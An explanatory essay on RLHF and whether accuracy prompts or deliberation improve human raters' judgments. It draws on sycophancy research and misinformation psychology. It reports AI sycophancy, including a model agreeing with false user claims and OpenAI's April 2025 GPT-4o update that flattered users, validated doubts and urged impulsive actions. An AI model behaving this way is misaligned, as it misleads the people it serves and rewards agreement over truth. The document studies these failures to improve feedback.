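# Whether prompting deliberation improves the quality of human feedback on AI outputs

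## How human judgments train AI models, and what better feedback would mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's opinions of its answers. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they like, and the first model learns to write answers that the second one scores highly. Developers have used RLHF on most of the well-known AI assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude. A known weakness of the method is that someone comparing two answers in a hurry may choose a false one because it sounds better or agrees with the user.

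Psychologists who study false news have found that people become somewhat less willing to share false headlines when they are first reminded about accuracy or slowed down. AI developers could use the same reminders and pauses to reduce similar carelessness among raters, the people whose judgments of AI answers they collect. Whether this would improve the judgments depends on how developers use them in training and on what "improve" means.

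### From one choice to a trained assistant

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) built a small example of this process in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. A user writes that the sun is yellow when viewed from space and asks what the assistant thinks. One answer agrees, and explains away photographs in which the sun looks white by claiming that NASA's cameras have filters that alter the colour. The other corrects the user, explaining that the yellow is an illusion caused by the atmosphere scattering blue light more than other colours. The agreeing answer is false, but it is fluent and includes a reply to the obvious objection. Sharma and colleagues showed pairs like this to crowd-workers who could not look anything up, and recorded which answer each worker preferred.

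Suppose a rater picks the answer that agrees with the user. The developer stores the user's message, both answers and the pick as one record of preference data. The developer then uses thousands of these records to train a reward model, which takes a message and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward.

The usual link between rewards and picks is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In its original form every item has a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If r stands for the logarithm of the strength, the formula becomes

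P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns the difference r(A) − r(B) into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is higher by 1, A has a 73% chance, and if it is higher by 2, an 88% chance. If it is lower by 1, A has a 27% chance. Adding ten to every reward leaves these probabilities the same because they depend only on the difference.

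Training infers rewards from raters' picks. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. If 65 raters in 100 chose the correction about the sun and 35 chose the agreeing answer, the best fit for that pair would score the correction higher by the logarithm of 65/35, about 0.62. If 60 chose the agreeing answer, that false answer would lead by about 0.41. A real reward model has to fit all its pairs at once, so it learns to reward whatever the chosen answers tend to have in common. One careless pick about the sun therefore has little effect unless raters make the same kind of pick on other subjects.

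Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry formula allows for unreliable raters. Purely random errors shrink the gap between two rewards without changing which answer scores higher. Errors that lean one way are more serious. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls Bradley–Terry "a useful approximation of human preferences", but the formula has no term for truth, so if raters favour answers that agree with them, those answers receive higher rewards.

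In the last stage, the reward model replaces the rater. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the assistant writes responses to a prompt, the training process scores them against the reward signals, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No rater reviews these responses individually, and small differences in reward can grow during training.

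This is no longer the only method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, still presents preference data, a Bradley–Terry reward model and optimisation as the standard sequence, but it also covers feedback generated by AI models and "direct" methods that use no separate reward model. Direct methods still start from somebody's choices between answers. The rater's care stops mattering only where an AI judge has replaced the human rater, and even then people may have supplied the judgments used to train the AI judge.

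### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair.

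OpenAI used user feedback both to train the update and to decide whether to launch it. During training, it added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but concedes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". According to OpenAI, this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before launch, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It launched the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

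The account is limited evidence about raters. It is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and it attributes the problem to a combination of changes, including how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI reported no run that removed only the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from ratings. Users who tap a thumb in passing are also doing something different from paid raters who compare two answers side by side. Still, users approved of the same model that made testers uneasy, and the approval was easier to count.

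### When agreement is a fault

An assistant that contradicted everyone would be no improvement on a sycophantic one. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) use arithmetic problems such as 18 − 12 to distinguish agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong.

| | User says the answer is 6 | User says the answer is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant gives the user's number | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
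| Assistant gives a different number | Incorrect disagreement | Correct disagreement |

The researchers counted an item only if the model got the sum right when the user had expressed no view, so that they did not mistake ignorance for sycophancy. They treated praise separately, classing "You are brilliant" as flattery whatever number followed it. Genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and praise were represented differently inside the models they examined, and the researchers could strengthen or weaken each one with little effect on the other two. Reducing an assistant's false agreement may therefore not reduce its flattery, and teaching raters not to reward false agreement may not stop them from rewarding flattery.

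Tone makes sycophancy harder to judge. The grading instructions in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) allow a polite opening such as "I understand why you might think that" if the answer then corrects the user. An answer that opens with "You are right" and then explains why the user is wrong often counts as sycophantic, because the opening is misleading. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) also warns against grouping politeness and cooperation with deference on matters of fact.

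Many conversations have no single correct answer to check against. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a test for sycophancy that requires three conditions: the user has given a cue, the answer has shifted towards it, and the shift has made the answer a less reliable guide to what is true or well supported. A comparison can expose such a shift even when the correct answer isn't known. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants to comment on the same argument twice, once for a user who said "I really like the argument" and once for a user who disliked it. Because the argument was the same both times, any difference in the verdict came from the user's opinion.

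### Four meanings of "better feedback"

In the simplest sense, better feedback is feedback that is more often correct. When a question has a right answer, such as what colour the sun is, researchers can count how often raters choose the response that contains it. But much of what people bring to an assistant, such as a draft letter or a quarrel with a sister, has no right answer to check against.

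Researchers can measure a rater's consistency without knowing which response is better. They show the rater the same pair of responses on two occasions and count how often the choices match. This measures only noise, so a rater who always picks the longer response, or always the one that agrees with the user, scores perfectly.

Agreement with experts can replace an answer key when judging a response takes training, as it does for medical advice or computer code. This measure is only as reliable as the experts, and some of their disagreement with lay raters will come from differences in taste. Several of the professionals who tested GPT-4o disliked its new tone, but OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

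In the sense closest to the GPT-4o affair, better feedback means that raters do not reward unwarranted agreement. Measuring this requires both columns of the table above, because a rater who rejects every agreeing answer will score perfectly when the user is mistaken and badly when the user is right. Sharma and colleagues assembled 266 misconceptions, about half from existing sources and the rest with GPT-4's help. Because the user is wrong in all of them, they can reveal raters who are too fond of agreement but would miss those who are too fond of contradiction. A reminder to watch for errors could plausibly push people from one fault to the other, so an experiment that used only false beliefs might overstate the reminder's benefit.

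### Prompts, friction and deliberation on a rating screen

An accuracy prompt is a short message or question that draws attention to accuracy without saying what is true. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, counted an intervention as an accuracy prompt if it came before people decided whether to share headlines, raised the idea of accuracy, and gave no information about whether any particular headline was true. In the version they tested most, people first judged the accuracy of one neutral headline. In other versions, people said how important it was to them to share only accurate news, or read that most other respondents thought it very important. When people compare pairs of AI answers, the prompt might be a question shown before the first pair: "How important is it to you to choose only answers that are accurate?" A note saying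 that the sun is white would be a fact-check rather than an accuracy prompt.

Friction is a delay or extra step before a person can act. *The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Nextdoor replaced its free text box for reporting "suspicious persons" with a series of questions, and rejected reports that described someone by race alone. Nextdoor said that racial profiling fell by 75%. The number of people who gave up partway through a report rose by 50%. A screen for rating AI answers could add friction by keeping the choice buttons grey for twenty seconds or by requiring a written reason. Fazio (2020), in *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, used the instruction "Please explain how you know that the headline is true or false", which would suit AI answers if "headline" were changed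 to "answer".

Deliberation is slower, effortful thinking that can revise a first impression. A rating screen can only give raters the opportunity to deliberate. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) observed the effects of deliberation in *Fake news, fast and slow*. Participants judged a headline within seven seconds while holding a pattern of dots in memory, then judged it again with no time limit and no memory task. A rating screen could copy this by asking for a snap choice between the two answers about the sun, then offering the same pair again with as much time as the rater wants. Comparing the two choices would show what the second look changed.

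The categories overlap. Garland and colleagues classify accuracy prompts as "cognitive" friction, and Fazio acknowledges that the request for an explanation may have worked by slowing people down, by making them consult what they already knew, or by suggesting that accuracy was expected of them. The terms are still worth separating because the methods take different amounts of time. A reminder takes a few seconds per session, while a timer or a text box adds time to every item. Neither guarantees any thought, since a rater can spend a twenty-second delay looking at a phone.

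### Reading the size of an effect

Experiments on these measures report results in different units, and the choice of unit can make the same result look small or large. Fazio asked 501 people how likely they were to share various headlines, on a scale from 1 to 6. For false headlines, the control group averaged 2.11 and those who first had to explain averaged 1.79. Cohen's d divides this difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary between people, so that researchers can compare results from different scales. Here d was 0.27, where a common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium.

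Fazio also found that 57% of the control group said they would be likely to share at least one false headline, compared with 39% of the explaining group. The difference is 18 percentage points, or 32% of the control group's figure. The same absolute change gives a larger percentage when the starting value is low. Across the 20 experiments that Pennycook and Rand pooled, accuracy prompts lowered willingness to share false headlines by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, a relative fall of 10%. The prompts also raised sharing discernment, which is how much more willing people are to share true headlines than false ones, by 0.038. That was a relative rise of 71.7%, because discernment started at only 0.053.

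Another distinction matters more for raters. Discrimination ability is how well a person tells true from false, and response bias is a general leaning towards one answer whatever the item. A person with a strong leaning can look skilled. In *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements*, participants correctly identified 79.2% of false news items but only 47.2% of true ones. They were calling a great deal of news false, and their discrimination was poor. (Each person saw only two false items, so the figures are rough.)

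*Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* (Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formulas for discrimination ability and response bias. Let H be the share of true items a person accepts and FA the share of false items they accept, and let z convert a share into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. Discrimination ability is d′ = z(H) − z(FA), which is not the same as Cohen's d. Response bias is c = −(z(H) + z(FA))/2, and a negative c means the person leans towards accepting items.

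An imaginary rater chooses the agreeing answer 90% of the time when the user is right and 40% of the time when the user is wrong. After an accuracy prompt, these rates fall to 80% and 25%. The rater rewards false agreement less often because their bias toward agreement has weakened (c moves from −0.51 to −0.08), but they are no better at telling when agreement is deserved (d′ is about 1.5 both before and after). The share of good choices would rise from 75% to 77.5% if users were right half the time, but fall from 87% to just under 80% if users were right 90% of the time.

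## Theories of why a prompt to think would help, do nothing or do harm

An accuracy prompt gives a rater no new facts about the question, so it can lead them to the correct answer only by getting them to use knowledge they already have. Psychologists disagree about how often people who share false news know enough to recognize it as false, and about whether they would act on that knowledge. In another line of research, best known for an experiment with strawberry jam, people who thought about the reasons for their preferences made worse choices than people who did not.

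### The inattention account

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, defend the most hopeful explanation. They argue that most people can tell true news from false fairly well and would rather not share falsehoods, but aren't thinking about accuracy when they decide what to share. They are scrolling past family photographs and cat videos, and the screen shows which friends liked each post.

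Their evidence starts with a gap between what people believe and what they share. In March 2020, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues showed 853 American social media users 15 true and 15 false headlines about the coronavirus (*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, 2020). They asked some participants whether each headline was accurate and others whether they would consider sharing it. Whether a headline was true had a large effect on accuracy judgments (d = 0.657) and very little effect on sharing decisions (d = 0.121). For the false headlines, 32.4% more people were willing to share them than rated them accurate. *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) reports the same kind of gap.

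In earlier work on political headlines, party loyalty might have distracted people from accuracy. The choice of topic in the coronavirus study addressed this possibility, because the gap still appeared even though Democrats and Republicans did not differ in which headlines they believed.

Pennycook and Rand express the account as a limited-attention utility model. Utility is the economists' word for how much an option is worth to the person choosing. The utility of sharing a piece of content x is

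U(x) = −a₁β₁F(x) + a₂β₂C₂(x) + … + aₙβₙCₙ(x)

F(x) records whether the content is false or misleading. C₂(x) to Cₙ(x) describe its other features, such as how funny it is or how well it suits the reader's party. The βs are preferences. β₁ is how much the reader dislikes sharing falsehoods, and the other βs are how much the reader cares about each remaining feature. The a's represent attention, and each is 1 if the reader is considering that feature when choosing and 0 if not. The minus sign means that falsehood lowers U, and the probability of sharing rises with U.

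In a standard economic model, every a equals 1, so people weigh everything they care about every time. In this model, by contrast, a person can consider only m of the n features at once, so the a's add up to m. Preferences stay the same from moment to moment, but the situation affects which features come to mind.

Suppose a false headline is funny and flatters the reader's party. The reader gives falsehood a weight of 3, party 2 and humour 1, and can keep only two features in mind. If those are party and humour, U is 2 + 1 = 3 and the reader will probably share the headline. If they are accuracy and party, U is −3 + 2 = −1 and the reader probably won't. The reader's values are the same in both cases. An accuracy prompt is supposed to make a₁ more likely to be 1 without changing any β.

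A competing explanation is that people knowingly share false news to provoke others or cause chaos. Reminding them about accuracy would do nothing, since they already know the headline is false. In Pennycook and Rand's experiments, accuracy prompts improved sharing discernment but asking how funny a headline was did not, so answering just any question first doesn't produce the effect. People who saw a prompt were also no more likely to say afterwards that sharing accurate news was important to them, as one would expect if the prompt had changed their attention and not their values. This is weak evidence, because people may overstate how much they value accuracy with or without a prompt. When the researchers fitted the model to their data, the average participant disliked sharing falsehoods at least as much as they liked sharing news that suited their politics. But the model's estimates of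 attention are inferred from people's choices, so they aren't independent evidence of what people were attending to.

*Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* proposes that the wording of the questions explains the gap. How researchers frame a sharing question changes how well the answers separate accurate statements from inaccurate ones, while the framing of an accuracy question makes no such difference. If that is right, some people who seem inattentive to accuracy are just answering the question they were asked. Similarly, a rater of AI outputs who is asked "Which answer do you prefer?" may be thinking well about a question that isn't about accuracy, and the developer could fix the problem by asking a different one.

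### Reasoning towards what suits

People can also want the truth and still reason towards the conclusion they like. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* distinguishes goals that people pursue deliberately from goals that operate automatically, and separates both from reasoning errors that require no motive. Someone influenced by an automatic goal would sincerely report that they had been trying to be accurate.

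*Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news* (Bryanov and Vziatysheva, 2021) describes an experiment by Moravec and colleagues in which 83 American business students judged 50 headlines while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. The students were more likely to trust headlines that matched their beliefs, and no more likely to believe true headlines than false ones. They focused on headlines they agreed with and ignored those that contradicted their beliefs. Warning flags on some of the headlines did not change their judgments.

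This makes it hard to separate attention cleanly from motive, because the students' beliefs seem to have directed their attention. It also suggests that accuracy prompts have a limit, since people who already think the headline that suits their views is the accurate one can take the reminder seriously and still share it.

### Three causes of rater error

A rater might pick the answer that agrees with the user about the sun for any of three reasons. They may know that the sun looks white from space but have compared the answers only on tone and thoroughness, without considering which was correct. They may have tried to judge correctness and been unable to, since the story about NASA's camera filters sounds plausible to anyone who has not heard of light scattering. Or they may have recognised the falsehood and chosen that answer anyway because it was kinder to the user.

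Someone in the last situation may not consider the choice an error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another.

An accuracy prompt should help raters who forgot to consider which answer was correct. Raters who cannot tell which answer is correct need a source to check or some training, and raters who prefer the kinder answer need a different instruction or a reason to follow it.

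A simple formula shows how much the cause matters. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published model. Take questions on which the user is wrong, so that the agreeable answer is always the incorrect one. Let a be the chance that a rater attends to correctness, k the chance that an attentive rater can tell which answer is correct, and g the chance of picking the agreeable answer when correctness plays no part. Then

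P(correct choice) = ak + (1 − ak)(1 − g)

With probability ak, the rater both asks and knows, and so chooses correctly. Otherwise the rater goes by other features and chooses correctly with probability 1 − g. Overall, the probability of a correct choice is P = 1 − g + gak, so raising a increases P by gk times the increase in a. If g is 0.6, a moderate pull towards agreement, and a prompt raises a from 0.5 to 0.8, then P rises from 0.61 to 0.74 when k is 0.7, but only from 0.46 to 0.50 when k is 0.2. The prompt helps most when raters know the subject and have a strong pull towards agreement.

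The formula so far assumes that a rater who spots the error acts on it. Suppose instead that raters with k = 0.7 base their choice on the error only 30% of the time. The prompt now raises P from 0.46 to 0.50, the same gain as for raters who mostly couldn't spot the error. An experimenter who saw only these choices would not know whether to hand out reference material or rewrite the instructions. To find out, the experimenter could ask some raters which answer they prefer and others which answer is correct, much as Pennycook and colleagues did with sharing and accuracy.

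When the user is right, the agreeable answer is correct, and P becomes ak + (1 − ak)g. With k at 0.7, the same rise in attention lifts P from 0.74 to 0.82. More attention therefore helps whether the user is right or wrong, whereas more suspicion of agreeable answers helps only when the user is wrong.

Raters may have less room to improve than people scrolling through social media, who aren't asked to evaluate anything. Developers ask raters which answer is better, so many raters may already be thinking about accuracy. In the example with k = 0.7, if a starts at 0.9, perfect attention would raise P only from 0.78 to 0.82.

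On the other hand, any inattention may affect many raters at once. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias, which the usual checks of agreement between raters would miss. A majority vote would not help either. If each rater has a 46% chance of being correct, a majority of 101 independent raters would pick the correct answer only about one time in five.

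### Thinking longer without knowing more

Deliberation could do more than an accuracy prompt, because a person who thinks for longer may work out something they did not see at first, though only if they have some knowledge to work with. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, tested this on 1,706 people using well-known reasoning problems. One describes Linda, who is outspoken and cares about social justice, and asks people to rank statements about her by how probable they are. Most people rank "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement cannot be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

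The researchers first checked whether participants knew the rule behind each problem. For the Linda problem, they used a question with no tempting wrong answer, such as whether a woman's car is more likely to be green, to have Bluetooth speakers, or to be green and have Bluetooth speakers. At least a day later, they told some participants to give the first answer that came to mind and others to reflect deeply, and let a control group answer in its own way.

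The rushed group got 52.2% of the problems right, the control group 58.9% and the reflective group 61.6%. Most of the gap between the rushed and reflective groups therefore came from the harm of rushing. The evidence for the 2.7-point gain from reflection was equivocal, since it depended on which other variables the researchers included in the analysis. For AI feedback, this means that an experiment comparing slow raters with hurried ones would exaggerate what a developer could gain by slowing down raters who already work at their own pace, though developers whose raters rush would have more to gain.

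Knowing the relevant rule made a clear difference. But the instruction to reflect was not detectably more helpful to people who knew the rule than to people who didn't. This is a problem for any theory that multiplies attention by ability, as the formula above does. It doesn't rule out such theories, because people with a more reflective disposition did benefit more from knowing the rule. Lawson and colleagues also describe an experiment in Nairobi in which Enke and colleagues offered participants a month's salary for correct answers. The participants took longer, but on five of the six tasks they did little or no better.

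### When giving reasons makes a choice worse

The classic evidence that thinking can do harm comes from Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991). They asked 49 college students to rate strawberry jams and compared the ratings with those of experts. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.11 for students who wrote about the jams and 0.55 for those who wrote about their studies.

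In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's did. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons can draw people's attention to criteria that don't matter much, while evaluating many attributes can move their ratings of every option towards the middle, which makes good options harder to tell from bad ones.

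AI developers could run into both problems. Requiring raters to write a reason might lead them to favour whatever is easiest to describe, such as length or tidy formatting. Asking for separate scores on eight qualities, such as tone and completeness, might make a clear overall impression less distinct.

Experts are a questionable standard for taste, because a student who disagrees with them about jam has not made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept this in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, so they measured whether people were happy with their own choices. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia two art posters, a Monet and a Van Gogh, and three humorous ones. After rating the posters, each woman picked one to take home. In the control group, 95% chose an art poster, compared with 64% of those who had first written down their reasons.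 When an experimenter telephoned about three and a half weeks later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

Wilson and colleagues think that people can't always put into words why they like something, so they give reasons that are easy to state. It is easier to say that a cat is funny than to say what is good about a Monet. People then adopt the opinion that their reasons support, but their original feeling returns weeks later.

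The MIT Press Reader raises several doubts about the jam study. The students' ratings closely matched their written reasons, perhaps because the students expected the experimenters to check for consistency. Most of them tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions, so they may have confused one jam with another in memory. In an early version of the study, five students explained each jam right after tasting it and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to be conclusive.

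Some writers have gone further than Wilson and Schooler and claimed that people make better complex decisions when they do not consciously think about them. This claim has held up poorly in later studies. In an early study, 60% of participants picked the best of four imaginary cars after a distracting task, compared with 25% after careful thought. But *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious* reports several failed replications, and a later Dutch experiment with almost 400 people found that about 60% chose the best option regardless of how they decided. These failures remove a large body of apparent support for the general idea that thinking makes choices worse, but they don't refute the jam and poster results, which concern the effect of stating reasons.

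McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that asking people to reason explicitly made their judgments worse on an "intuitive" task and better on an "analytic" one. That would explain why writing a reason could hurt a choice between posters but help a rater check a claim about light scattering. Knowledge probably matters too. In earlier work on political opinions, Wilson and two other colleagues found that analysing reasons changed the views of people who knew little about politics, but not of people who knew a lot.

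Reflection can also make a bad choice look better supported without changing it. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes an experiment in which people chose their favourite jam, then justified a jam they had not chosen when experimenters secretly switched the jars and asked them to explain their choice. A rater who has already picked the agreeing answer about the sun could similarly write that it was "more thorough". The risk should be lower if the rater has to explain before choosing, and lower again if the opinion is someone else's. Ordinary users rating replies to their own messages have much more reason to defend the opinion than paid workers do.

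### Preferences made on the spot

Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* that people often have no preference until someone asks for one, and that they then put one together from whatever the question brings to mind. The accounts so far all assume that raters already have a preference, which attention or reflection can bring out or distort.

His main evidence comes from gambles. In a study at a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets:

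| | Win | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12 chance of 12 chips | 1/12 chance of 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12 chance of 79 chips | 10/12 chance of 5 chips |

The safer bet and the long shot are each worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when the experimenters asked people for the lowest price they would accept for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet priced the long shot higher. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price makes people think about the amounts of money, while choosing makes them think more about the chance of winning.

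The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit this result, allowing for 13 possible objections. The reversals persisted, and larger payoffs did not remove them either. Researchers eventually eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can learn to be consistent, but under conditions quite unlike a rating task in which nobody tells raters whether their last choice was good.

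Slovic also reports that people give more weight to the most important feature when they choose between two options than when they adjust one option to match the other. When offered two road safety programmes, 67% of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice. One reason may be that a choice based on the most important feature is easy to justify. If raters regard accuracy as the most important feature of an answer, they may already give it more weight when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately.

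Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to RLHF. They distinguish constructed preferences, which give partial information about what a rater cares about, from "non-attitudes", which are answers from people who have no opinion but have to choose. They report signs of both in two RLHF datasets. Thinking harder won't uncover an opinion that a rater doesn't have. But the researchers expect raters to have real preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other.

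If raters do construct their preferences, an accuracy prompt helps shape them. Slovic cites a proposal he made with Gregory and Lichtenstein that researchers who ask people to value something should work like architects, openly helping them build a defensible judgment, rather than like archaeologists looking for an existing one. A developer who took that advice would have to define a good judgment before designing the prompt.

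### Facts, morals and taste

The accounts differ most clearly across kinds of questions. A user might claim that the sun is yellow, ask for approval after cutting off contact with a sister, or share a poem and hope for praise. In each case the rater compares an answer that pleases the user with a more critical one.

| If the main influence on raters is… | Factual claim | Moral question | Matter of taste |
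|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | An accuracy prompt helps if they know the subject | It helps only if they have a view that they had overlooked | It does little, except to expose undeserved praise |
| Inability to judge | It does nothing without a source or training | It does nothing, and there may be no source to give them | It does nothing for raters who can't judge poems |
| Preference for agreement | It does little, even if they see the error | It does little, and reflection may supply excuses | It does little, since praise is what they want to reward |
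| Reasons that displace good impressions | Writing a reason usually helps, because they can check it | The effect could go either way | Writing a reason does most harm |
| Preferences made on the spot | The prompt has a limited effect where the facts are clear | Choices follow the wording of the prompt | Choices follow the wording and the format |

The effect of a prompt to think is hardest to predict on moral questions, because only some raters have a settled view. A rater with firm convictions about family quarrels could benefit from a reminder to consult those convictions. A rater without any may take a cue from the prompt, favouring the critical answer if it asks about honesty and the approving one if it asks about kindness. An experimenter could test this by changing only the word "honesty" to "kindness" in the prompt. If ratings shifted towards the critical answer with the first word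 and the approving answer with the second, the prompt would be supplying the standard as well as drawing attention to it.

Feedback on a poem can depend on facts as well as taste. An assistant that praises a poem's perfect rhymes has made a factual claim, and a rater who stops to read the poem can check it.

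## Experiments and field trials of accuracy prompts in news sharing

Most of the evidence on accuracy prompts comes from one kind of online survey. Researchers recruit social media users and split them at random into two groups. One group first judges whether a single headline on a neutral subject is accurate. Everyone then sees a series of true and false headlines, laid out like Facebook posts, and says how likely they would be to share each one, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 6 (extremely likely). Because the groups are assigned at random, any reliable difference between them should come from the opening question.

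Researchers may present the opening headline as a pretest for another study, so that people have accuracy in mind without suspecting that the experimenters expect them to be careful.

### The first results

Pennycook and colleagues ran such a survey with 856 Americans in mid-March 2020, using the 30 coronavirus headlines from their comparison of accuracy judgments with sharing decisions. In the control group, people were hardly more willing to share true headlines than false ones (d = 0.05, not significantly different from zero). In the prompted group, the difference was d = 0.14. The researchers described this as nearly tripling sharing discernment, but discernment started close to zero and rose by only 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1.

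Three similar experiments with political headlines appeared in *Nature* the following year. Pennycook and colleagues ran two of them in 2017, with 1,158 and 1,248 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They ran the third in 2019 with 1,286 people from Lucid, a survey supplier whose samples resemble the American population more closely. In all three, prompted participants became less willing to share false headlines.

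In the coronavirus data, the prompt's effect on the sharing of each headline correlated strongly with how accurate other people had rated that headline (r = 0.76). The more accurate a headline looked, the more the prompt favoured it. This fits the inattention account, but it also means a prompt could backfire when a falsehood is convincing. A rater who finds the story about NASA's camera filters plausible might choose it more readily after a reminder about accuracy.

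### Twenty experiments pooled

Pennycook and Rand pooled all 20 experiments on accuracy prompts that their group had run in the United States between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants in total. The group had never published 11 of them, so the pool avoids the common problem of researchers publishing only their successful experiments. Pennycook and Rand also analysed all 20 in the same way. However, pooling cannot correct for methods the experiments shared, such as how the group chose headlines.

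The 10% fall in willingness to share false headlines came with no significant change for true ones. On the scale from 0 to 1, willingness to share averaged 0.341 for false headlines and 0.396 for true ones without a prompt, and 0.309 and 0.404 with one. If these averages are treated as the shares of headlines that people accepted, which is only approximately right, discrimination ability (d′) rises from about 0.15 to 0.26, while response bias (c) barely changes, from 0.34 to 0.37. By this rough estimate, the prompts made people more discriminating and not just more cautious, but people were still very poor at separating true from false when deciding what to share.

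Different kinds of prompt had broadly similar effects, and combinations seemed to do more:

| Prompt | Rise in sharing discernment (0 to 1 scale) | Fall in willingness to share false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Judging one neutral headline | 0.034 | 8.2% |
| Other prompts, with no headline to judge | 0.039 | 11.0% |
| Judging a headline, repeated or combined with other prompts | 0.054 | 16.5% |

The rows come from partly different experiments, so the advantage of combining prompts could reflect different headlines or participants. Epstein, Berinsky and colleagues (2021) compared several prompts more directly in *Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online*. According to Pennycook and Rand's review of this research, a longer exercise in which people judged several headlines and learned whether each answer was right doubled sharing discernment. Telling people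 that others think accuracy is important did little by itself. Pennycook and Rand suggest that this message also makes people think about social approval, which draws some of their attention away from accuracy. Asking raters about accuracy might therefore work better than telling them how much other raters value it.

The pooled data also show which participants responded to the prompt. Eight experiments included attention checks, instructions hidden in a block of text to catch people who aren't reading, and about a third of participants failed most of them. The prompt had no detectable effect on this third, whose discernment rose by 0.007, compared with 0.039 for everyone else. The checks came after the prompt, however, so the prompt may have influenced who passed. The effect was also larger for people who did well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, although even people who got every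 puzzle wrong improved somewhat. A reminder therefore seems to help least with participants who click through without reading, and a developer would probably want to identify such raters by other means.

Accuracy prompts worked better on MTurk than on the more representative panels, perhaps because MTurk workers read survey questions more carefully. That is mildly encouraging for AI developers, since MTurk workers do small online tasks for money and so are more like paid raters than the general public is.

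### The replication dispute

Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions*, repeated the coronavirus experiment for a programme that the Center for Open Science runs to test published findings. Independent reviewers checked their plan beforehand. Under the programme's rules, they had to recruit enough people for a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters the size of the original. If they found no effect, they had to recruit enough more people for the same chance of detecting one half the original size.

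The replication found no significant effect among its first 701 participants. Discernment was 0.005 higher in the prompted group (p = 0.67), and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about two times in three. The researchers then recruited another 882 people. Among all 1,583 participants, the prompt raised discernment by 0.015 (p = 0.017), less than two-fifths of the 0.039 increase in the original study. Discernment in the prompted group was 1.4 times that of the control group, compared with 2.8 times in the original.

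The p-value overstates the strength of the second result. The researchers analyzed the data twice, which raises the chance of a false positive, and the plan they followed did not correct for this. They also calculated a Bayes factor, which showed that the data were only about 1.7 times more likely if the prompt worked than if it didn't.

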